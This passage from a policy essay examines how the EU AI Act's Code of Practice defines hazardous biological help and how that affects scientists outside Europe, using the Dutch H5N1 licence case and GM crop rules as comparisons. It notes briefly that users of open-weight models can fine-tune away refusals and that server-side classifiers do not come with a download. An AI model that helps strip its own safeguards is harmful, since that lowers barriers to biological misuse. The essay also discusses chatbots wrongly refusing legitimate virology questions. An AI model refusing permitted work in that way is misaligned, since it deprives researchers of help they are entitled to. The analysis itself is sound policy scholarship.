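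Hopkins, who works on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the Commission could do this without changing the law. It could state that protein sequences and DNA are languages, since the guidelines never expressly limit "language" to human language. Or it could rely on paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which makes an exception for models that fail the usual test but are still highly general. She prefers general guidance over separate decisions on each model, because the AI Office might never examine some of them.

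The exception in paragraph 20 seems a more convincing way to cover protein models than treating protein sequences as language. The guidelines' reasons for singling out language apply much better to human language than to protein sequences. The exception depends on what a model can do, which is closer to the Act's own definition. The Commission would still have to explain why a protein model qualifies when a weather model doesn't.

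Qureshi and colleagues further suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model directly, but that would take time. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's dual-use export controls, which don't currently list them, although export controls do little about misuse inside the Union.

None of these changes would cover every biological tool. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins argues that commercial models such as the largest ESM3 don't qualify for that exemption, but a similar model that a university built only for research might. The American state laws don't cover these tools either, because they apply only to foundation models trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations, about a hundred times as many as the largest ESM3 used.

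The Code can cover biological tools indirectly. If a chatbot can operate a protein model by itself, the chatbot's company has to consider what the two can do together, because access to tools is part of the systemic risk assessment. But the Code does not apply to someone who downloads the protein model and runs it separately. The virologist could therefore use ESM3 on her own computer to study a viral protein, even if a chatbot refused to discuss that protein.

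### What binds Meta and the Chinese laboratories

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are a different gap because the Act does cover the most powerful ones. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. A company outside the EU that puts such a model on the EU market must comply with Article 55 and appoint a representative in the EU, whether or not it has signed the Code.

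This applies to Meta as well as to Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because these companies have not signed the Code, the AI Office would have to base its case on the more general wording of Article 55 and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

Meta also has duties in the United States if it trains a model above 10^26 operations. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, which covers open weights. The same definition would apply to a Chinese company, but New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A state attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a developer with no American office.

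A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's class but outside all three state laws. One trained with 8 × 10^24 would be below the EU and state thresholds, even if efficient training had made it very good at biology. The Commission could still designate it as part of the EU's class. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

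China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They have little effect on someone in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model and runs it there.

Public enforcement in Europe has so far consisted mainly of requests for information, some of them to Chinese companies. If the Commission required a company to withdraw an open-weight model, new downloads from the company's own website would stop, but the copies people already had would remain.

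### What a user can do with a downloaded model

A downloaded model lacks most of its developer's safeguards. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. The developer also can't vet users or suspend their accounts. The user can retrain the model on a small set of examples until it stops refusing. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the user would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

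Anterola and colleagues include this difference in their calculation of expected harm. They multiply the harm a model could cause by a number for the way the company releases it:

**harm under a release method = exposure factor × harm through a public service**

A public service has a factor of 1. Restricted access has a lower factor, and open weights can have a higher one because users can copy the model, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. In an invented example, a public chatbot that added 100 expected casualties a year would add 20 with vetted access, at a factor of 0.2, and 300 with open weights, at a factor of 3. The researchers set their own factors by judgement and describe the evidence for them as the weakest part of their model.

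People who modify a model also have few duties under the Act. According to the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it usually has no obligations as a provider. The original company can argue that it released the model with safeguards.

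Measure 5.1's robustness requirement would make it difficult for a signatory to release a dangerous open-weight model. In practice, the company has to show that the model is acceptable without its refusals. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. It trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even this version was below its High threshold. It also compared the model with other open-weight models and found that releasing it would add little to what people could already download.

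### Why weaker models lose their security duties

The Code also refers to open-weight models in Commitment 6, which requires signatories to protect their models from theft but exempts any model less capable than at least one that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free, so making a company spend millions on guarding it would be pointless. The exemption applies only to security, so the company must still assess the model's biological risks and add safeguards.

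The comparison could go wrong if a company looked only at general ability. Suppose an open-weight model is better than a company's model at programming, mathematics and law, but worse at virology because the company trained its model on more biological data. The open-weight model would be better overall, but a thief interested in biology would still want the company's model. On a careful reading, the open-weight model would therefore have to be at least as capable in each dangerous area, although the Code doesn't say this explicitly.

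The exemption also lets companies that haven't signed the Code affect how it applies. If a laboratory in China released a stronger model for download, signatories in California could stop applying the Code's security measures to their older models without any decision by the AI Office. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, a developer can't use an open-weight chatbot's answers to show that dangerous information was already public, because the exclusion for public information counts only sources other than foundation models.

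### How much the gaps weaken the definition

The remaining protection depends on the gap between the best restricted models and the best open ones. For example, suppose that in the invented attack, where a beginner has a one in a thousand chance of success without AI, the best restricted chatbot would raise that chance to four in a thousand and the best downloadable model would raise it to two in a thousand.

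If the restricted chatbot's safeguards worked perfectly, a beginner who wanted help would turn to the downloadable model, and the chance of success would be two in a thousand instead of four. The safeguards would have cut the extra successes due to AI from three in a thousand attempts to one. If an open-weight model later became as capable as the restricted one, the same safeguards would remove none of the added risk.

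The safeguards would have some value even then, because many people would not know how to run an open-weight model or would give up after a refusal. Large models also need expensive hardware, although people can often rent access from a hosting company. But these obstacles mostly stop people who aren't very determined.

The gaps therefore affect the two parts of the Code's clause differently. The part about lowering barriers mainly concerns beginners, who tend to use popular chatbots, and the largest American providers of those chatbots have signed the safety chapter. The part about increasing the impact of an attack mainly concerns skilled people, who can run a downloaded model or a biological design tool themselves. The definition has much less effect on such models and tools.

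Legitimate scientists are affected unevenly. The virologist could get an answer from an open-weight model without explaining her work to anyone, but it might be less accurate than the one a restricted chatbot withholds. A scientist whose university allows only approved commercial services wouldn't have that option. The European definition can still shape the answers most people get from the best-known chatbots, but it can't be a worldwide definition of hazardous biology while capable models aren't subject to it.

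## Should a regional regulator decide what biology is hazardous for everyone?

Even with these gaps, the European rule could influence what a scientist in Kenya learns from a well-known chatbot, so it needs a justification that both she and Europeans could accept. In 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said the EU was not trying "to de facto legislate for the entire world" and that doing so "would not be proper", according to Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024).

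### Two different powers

A regulator can require companies to assess biological risk, or it can decide for itself which biology is hazardous. A required assessment would barely affect a virologist in Nairobi, because a company can test its model thoroughly and still let it answer all her questions. But if the regulator decides that a topic she asks about is hazardous, the model may refuse to answer.

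International rules on weapons sometimes separate the power to require controls from the power to choose what is controlled. Enemark (2017) explains in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to adopt effective domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution largely leaves each state to choose which items to control. The EU's dual-use regulation goes further by listing the pathogens itself.

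The Code mainly requires assessment. Signatories must examine biological risk, but they define their own risk tiers and choose which topics their models refuse. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes the AI Act similarly, calling it "very procedural" because developers keep a lot of freedom as long as they document and justify their choices.

The AI Office could still partly decide what is hazardous, for example by rejecting a company's baseline for uplift or by treating a score on its own virology test as a warning sign. It would then be doing more than checking that an assessment took place. Objections to the EU's authority over foreign users therefore have limited force against the Code as companies now apply it, but they would have more if the AI Office began to define "significantly".

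### Why Europe might act for others

An engineered epidemic could start anywhere, so a filter that covered only Europe would not protect Europeans, and a filter that covered only one other country would not protect the people there either. This is a good reason for a common standard, and the EU was early in writing one.

But that doesn't show that Europe should write the definition. Too much caution can also harm people in other countries. Suppose an engineered epidemic would kill ten million people, and a strict filter lowers its yearly chance by one in 100,000. On average, the filter saves 100 lives a year. If it also slows the scientists who watch for natural outbreaks, and so raises the yearly chance of an equally deadly natural epidemic by two in 100,000, it causes 200 deaths a year. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. But Enemark counts forgone benefits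 as a harm when he weighs the dangers of sharing research, and a regulator that looked only at misuse would miss that harm.

Supporters of the Code can also argue that without it, a few companies, most of them in California, would still decide what biology is hazardous, and Kenyan voters would have no more say than they do now. Anthropic's terms exclude several countries, including China, Iran and Russia, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company also banned the scientists in its five biological cases while it was unsure of their aims.

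The US government might also decide what biology is hazardous for everyone. Its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models affected users in Europe and elsewhere, according to China Daily (2026). *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026) reported that Virkkunen replied that Europe was "not a security risk" and called powerful AI models "a shared global challenge". European users had lost a service because of a government they hadn't elected, and the virologist could make the same complaint about the EU.

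Under European supervision, an American company still writes the filter, and the US government can still cut off access. The virologist gains a regulator that can question the company, but that regulator has little reason to raise her concerns.

The Code has better democratic credentials than a company policy. Anyone can read it, hundreds of people and organisations commented on the drafts, and the EU courts have the final word on the law behind it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the process as a "playbook" that other governments could use to make democratic decisions about AI. It also records complaints that American companies had privileged access, and that the fast drafting and the technical knowledge required kept some people out.

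The text is much more open to the public than its application. The companies' full reports are confidential, as are most of their discussions with the AI Office. The courts are also more useful to companies than to users. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can ask the EU courts to annul an act that is addressed to them or, in certain other cases, concerns them directly. A provider could challenge a fine this way. A chatbot's refusal is the company's act, so the virologist would have no Commission decision to challenge.

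### What users abroad lack

The virologist can't vote in European elections, would get no notice if the AI Office changed its view of what counts as dangerous help, and has no right of appeal. The lack of a vote is harder to correct than the other two faults. A microbiologist in Paris also lacks notice and an appeal, so the EU could correct those for everyone without answering any difficult question about foreigners.

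Defenders of the Code can reply that every country's product rules affect foreigners who had no vote on them, and that people in Nairobi don't elect the boards of AI companies either. Both points are true, but the first is more persuasive for a rule about vacuum cleaner noise than for one that could limit access to scientific explanations.

European precaution may also suit a Kenyan researcher badly. A laboratory that watches for animal viruses in places where they often infect people urgently needs good explanations. If it also has fewer specialists to consult than an institute in Paris, an AI model's refusal harms it more. The best answer to this objection is that the Code doesn't impose a European level of caution, because each company decides what risk is acceptable. Also, an engineered epidemic might do most damage in countries with few intensive-care beds, so Kenyans might choose a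 stricter rule than Europeans would, but the Code gave their government no formal role in the decision.

Another concern is competence. The AI Act regulates a market, and most of the staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They may be well qualified to judge whether a company has protected its model from theft, but that doesn't qualify them to judge which questions about viral proteins are routine.

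The Commission can reply that the AI Office doesn't review research projects, and that it has hired a consortium with expertise in biology. This is convincing as long as the office only checks whether a company tested its model properly. But choosing between experts and beginners as the baseline for a virology test is a scientific judgement that affects scientists, and a consortium chosen through a tender has no mandate from them to make it.

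### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

A European government has already had to decide whether a piece of virology research was too dangerous to share worldwide. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. He wanted to publish the work in *Science*, an American journal.

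In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended publishing the H5N1 research without important details. Its chair denied wanting the United States to dominate what was essentially a global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication because the results would help countries monitor H5N1. The American board accepted a revised paper in March, although a third of its members remained opposed.

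According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier had similarly argued that scientists in affected countries needed the details most, because they might find the same mutations in the wild during surveillance and have to act quickly.

The Dutch government then stepped in. The American debate had surprised it, and it saw an export licence as "the only instrument available", according to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a presentation by the Dutch biosecurity researcher van der Bruggen (2015). The EU's dual-use regulation covers technology related to listed viruses, including highly pathogenic H5 strains, but exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Enemark writes that no European government had ever required an export permit for a scientific manuscript.

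Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. If he had published without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). *Science* published the paper in June, and his employer took the government to court over the principle.

In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the Dutch government. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. It added that the exceptions should be read strictly and that scientists had no right to decide whether their own work was basic.

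In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. It reasoned that the medical centre had no case because it had received its licence. The Dutch government believed the proceedings had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen, speaking that August, saw a "continuing lack of clarity about the legal basis" for such licences. He thought most people assumed that scientists still had to apply, but that someone who objected could go to court before applying.

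After nearly three years of litigation, scientists still didn't know whether the rule applied to them. Its reach also depended on which pathogens the EU regulation listed. Fouchier told CIDRAP that the 2013 ruling would not affect his work on H7N9, which had infected 135 people that year and killed 43, because the regulation didn't list that strain.

In the Dutch case, Fouchier was in most ways better off than the virologist. He received a formal decision from his own government about one manuscript, with a date and a legal basis, and his employer could sue. She gets a refusal from a foreign company and may not know which rule, if any, caused it. But his paper contained new results, whereas a chatbot mostly explains and combines published work, so a refusal may delay her without keeping the knowledge from her.

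The case shows that the choice of decision-maker matters. A biosecurity panel wanted to withhold details that participants at a health meeting wanted to share, and export officials made the final decision because export law was the only law that seemed to apply. The scientists abroad who stood to benefit from the paper had no part in the Dutch proceedings.

Enemark proposed a compromise for cases where a government can't tell whether publication would do more good than harm. The government could license a "targeted export" of the findings to selected recipients. This resembles trusted access to an AI model and has the same weakness, because whoever chooses the recipients decides which foreign scientists to trust.

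### Genetically modified crops

European rules on genetically modified (GM) crops affected people outside Europe. Companies need EU authorisation before they can sell food or animal feed from a GM variety in Europe, and from 1998 to 2004 the EU authorised no new varieties. Exporting countries had to consider what European buyers would accept.

Argentina provides some of the clearest evidence of European influence. From the late 1990s until about 2012, it generally approved new GM varieties for its farmers only after the EU had approved them for import. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a severe food shortage because the shipments could contain GM grain. The government cited health concerns but also worried about its agricultural exports to Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in his 2008 book *Starved for Science* that European attitudes, spread through trade,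 aid and campaign groups, had kept GM crops out of much of Africa.

Other countries, however, accepted GM crops. Argentina planted GM soya widely from 1996, and Europeans bought it to feed their livestock. South Africa grew GM maize while exporting other food to Europe. Several of Zambia's neighbours accepted GM food aid, though some asked donors to mill the grain first so that nobody could plant it.

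Kenya's experience doesn't fit the simple account either, because Europe's influence there came through a discredited study. Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012 after a French study reported tumours in rats, and kept the ban for almost ten years. The EU's food safety agency had rejected the study, and the journal later retracted it.

European market rules therefore seem to have mattered most to governments with exports to protect. This is the main reason the analogy with chatbots and biology fails. A Kenyan farmer might avoid a GM variety to keep a European customer, but the virologist has nothing to sell to Europe. The rule affects her as a customer of an American supplier. Farmers could also look up which varieties the EU had approved, while the Code has no such list. But the EU has more reason to care about biology abroad than about GM crops abroad, because an epidemic that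 starts in Kenya could kill Europeans, while a GM crop that stays there does them little harm.

Governments could also contest the crop rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Like the appeal court in Amsterdam, it ruled only on procedure.

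### One experiment among several

Crum suggests that the EU should stop thinking of itself as the world's rule-setter. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", which describes how independent governments can deal with a shared problem when nobody yet knows the best solution. The governments agree on broad goals, such as safety and innovation, but choose their own methods, watch each other's results and copy what works. Over time their rules may converge, or stay different because conditions differ.

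He places the Brussels effect at one extreme of a spectrum, where other countries widely accept the EU as the worldwide rule-setter, and experimentalist governance at a more moderate point. He thinks the AI Act's influence abroad fits the experimentalist account better, partly because the Act leaves much open to revision. He also expects the EU to learn as much from other governments as they learn from it.

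The EU and California already provide the beginnings of an experiment in defining biological hazard. The Code sets no baseline for dangerous help, while California excludes information that people could get from sources other than AI models. Regulators could compare how many legitimate questions companies refuse and how many dangerous requests get through under each approach, then revise their rules. The EU would then only need to claim that its definition was worth testing and that it would change it if others did better, not that the definition was right for countries such as Kenya.

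Crum doesn't discuss biological weapons, which make it harder for governments to learn from one another's rules. Biological attacks are so rare that ten years without one would be almost no evidence that a lax rule was safe, so regulators would have to compare proxies such as refusal rates and uplift trials. The effects of a rule also wouldn't stay in one country. If one government's rule failed and an epidemic followed, other countries would suffer too. And when a company removes dangerous material from its training data, it does so for every country at once, which leaves no unfiltered group for comparison.

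Crum's approach therefore works better for limiting mistaken refusals than for preventing catastrophe. Governments could safely try different ways to limit such refusals, but they would need to agree beforehand on what help no chatbot should give.

The comparison would also need to include Kenya. Crum expects smaller countries to take part through international forums. Chatham House recommends that the AI Office share what it learned from writing the Code with regulators elsewhere and with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, of which Kenya was a founding member in 2024.

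### What could make the rule fairer

The most modest remedy would be for the AI Office to set only a minimum standard. It could require companies to block a narrow range of help that nearly every government would consider dangerous, and leave the rest to companies and other regulators. Most governments have already accepted the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so this standard would need little new agreement about values.

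The virologist would gain less than it seems, because a floor limits what the AI Office demands but a company may block far more than the floor requires. To protect her, the Code would also need a category of biology that signatories must normally keep open, like the "Related Biology" tier in the BioTIER benchmark. Someone would still have to define that category. A mistake could also be dangerous, so the definition would have to start with plainly harmless material and widen as evidence accumulated.

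Publishing reasons would be easier. The Commission already publishes many of its competition decisions with business secrets removed. When the AI Office accepts or rejects a company's biological criteria, it could publish a short statement of the baseline it used and why, without naming the company or revealing test questions. Scientists anywhere could then object, and other governments could compare the statement with their own rules. Companies might be less frank in private talks if they expected a public summary, and the office depends heavily on what they tell it. A summary also wouldn't tell the virologist why a filter stopped her question, because only the company knows that.

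An appeal route would address her case. EU law already gives users of online platforms something similar. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post must normally give reasons, and large platforms must handle complaints. The Act protects people in the EU and mainly concerns what users post, so it wouldn't help a user in Kenya whom a chatbot refuses to answer. But it shows that the EU can require reasons and appeals from companies that make enormous numbers of automated decisions.

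The cost of handling appeals may be manageable. If a company blocked 100,000 biology questions a day and users appealed 1% of the blocks, it would have 1,000 appeals to review. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would need to know biology, and because attackers would appeal too, they would have to check who was asking as well as what they asked. Appeals would probably work better for decisions about a person's access than for single questions. If a company denied a scientist trusted access, she could ask someone else to review her application.

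That reviewer should be independent of the company and preferably of any government. After the H5N1 affair, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission to advise scientists on the security side of their work. According to Arms Control Law, the Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision, and Van der Bruggen, who had worked there, objected that dual use involves more than export control and that both offices were part of the government. A similar commission for AI could hear appeals, but companies would have to agree to follow its decisions, or the EU would have to require them to.

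Seats for scientists from outside the EU would cost very little. Some non-Europeans already have influence. Yoshua Bengio, for example, works in Montreal and helped lead the drafting of the Code. Researchers from regions where dangerous animal viruses circulate would bring different knowledge, especially about which questions come up in ordinary virus surveillance. The AI Office could ask them to review its biology tests and any guidance on the CBRN clause.

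Individual experts can't speak for their countries, and a regulator might point to one Kenyan member as proof that it had consulted Africa. Academies, such as the African Academy of Sciences in Nairobi, could reduce that risk by nominating members. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* (Fears and ter Meulen, 2015) describes a joint working group that European academies have already set up on research that gives viruses new properties.

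### Handing the decision to an international body

"I see that global rules are really needed here," Virkkunen told reporters in Dublin in September 2026, according to Axadle Times, and she called cyber and biological risks very serious. Her remark followed Anthropic's report on the misuse of its models. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*, citing Politico, also connects it with a former Anthropic engineer's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, so it wasn't only about biology. Virkkunen also said that the EU required companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but that this wasn't required worldwide.

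"Global rules" could mean that other governments adopt Europe's duty to assess risk, or that they decide together what counts as hazardous. Virkkunen's example about loss of control fits the first meaning better. A duty to assess risk would also be far easier to agree on, and Resolution 1540 is a precedent for a duty that binds every state but leaves most of the details to them.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, wants an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Calea Europeană. Inspectors can't count dangerous explanations the way they can measure and seal nuclear material, so an AI agency would have to test models. It would then face the same choice of baseline as the AI Office.

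Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council on 23 September to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The Biological Weapons Convention already bans its members from making such weapons, whatever the "method of production". A new ban might still commit governments to act against misuse, but it would not settle whether a chatbot may explain how a virus infects human cells.

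The Convention's text shows why agreement on that would be hard. Article III forbids states to assist anyone in acquiring biological weapons, while Article X requires them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. Enemark writes that many developed countries have long been reluctant to share certain biotechnology with some developing ones for fear of misuse. The same dispute would arise in any talks about chatbots.

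Washington is another obstacle. On 1 September Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. Virkkunen argued at the same summit that the European and American approaches differ little in practice, because Europe regulates in advance and the United States often does so through court cases. That difference matters a great deal for a pandemic, because a court can only compensate survivors after the harm is done.

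The UN does offer the virologist's government a seat. All UN members met for the first time specifically to discuss AI governance at the Global Dialogue, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). But nearly 200 governments would be slow to agree on technical thresholds, and the Security Council, which can act faster, has only fifteen members, five of them with a veto.

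The World Health Organization might be a better place to start, because its members include almost every country and its staff know disease surveillance. It could convene virologists from several regions to advise on which kinds of help are dangerous and which are routine, and the AI Office could consider their advice when interpreting the clause. The advice would have no legal force. In 2012 a WHO meeting recommended publishing Fouchier's paper in full, but two months later the Dutch government still made him apply for a licence.
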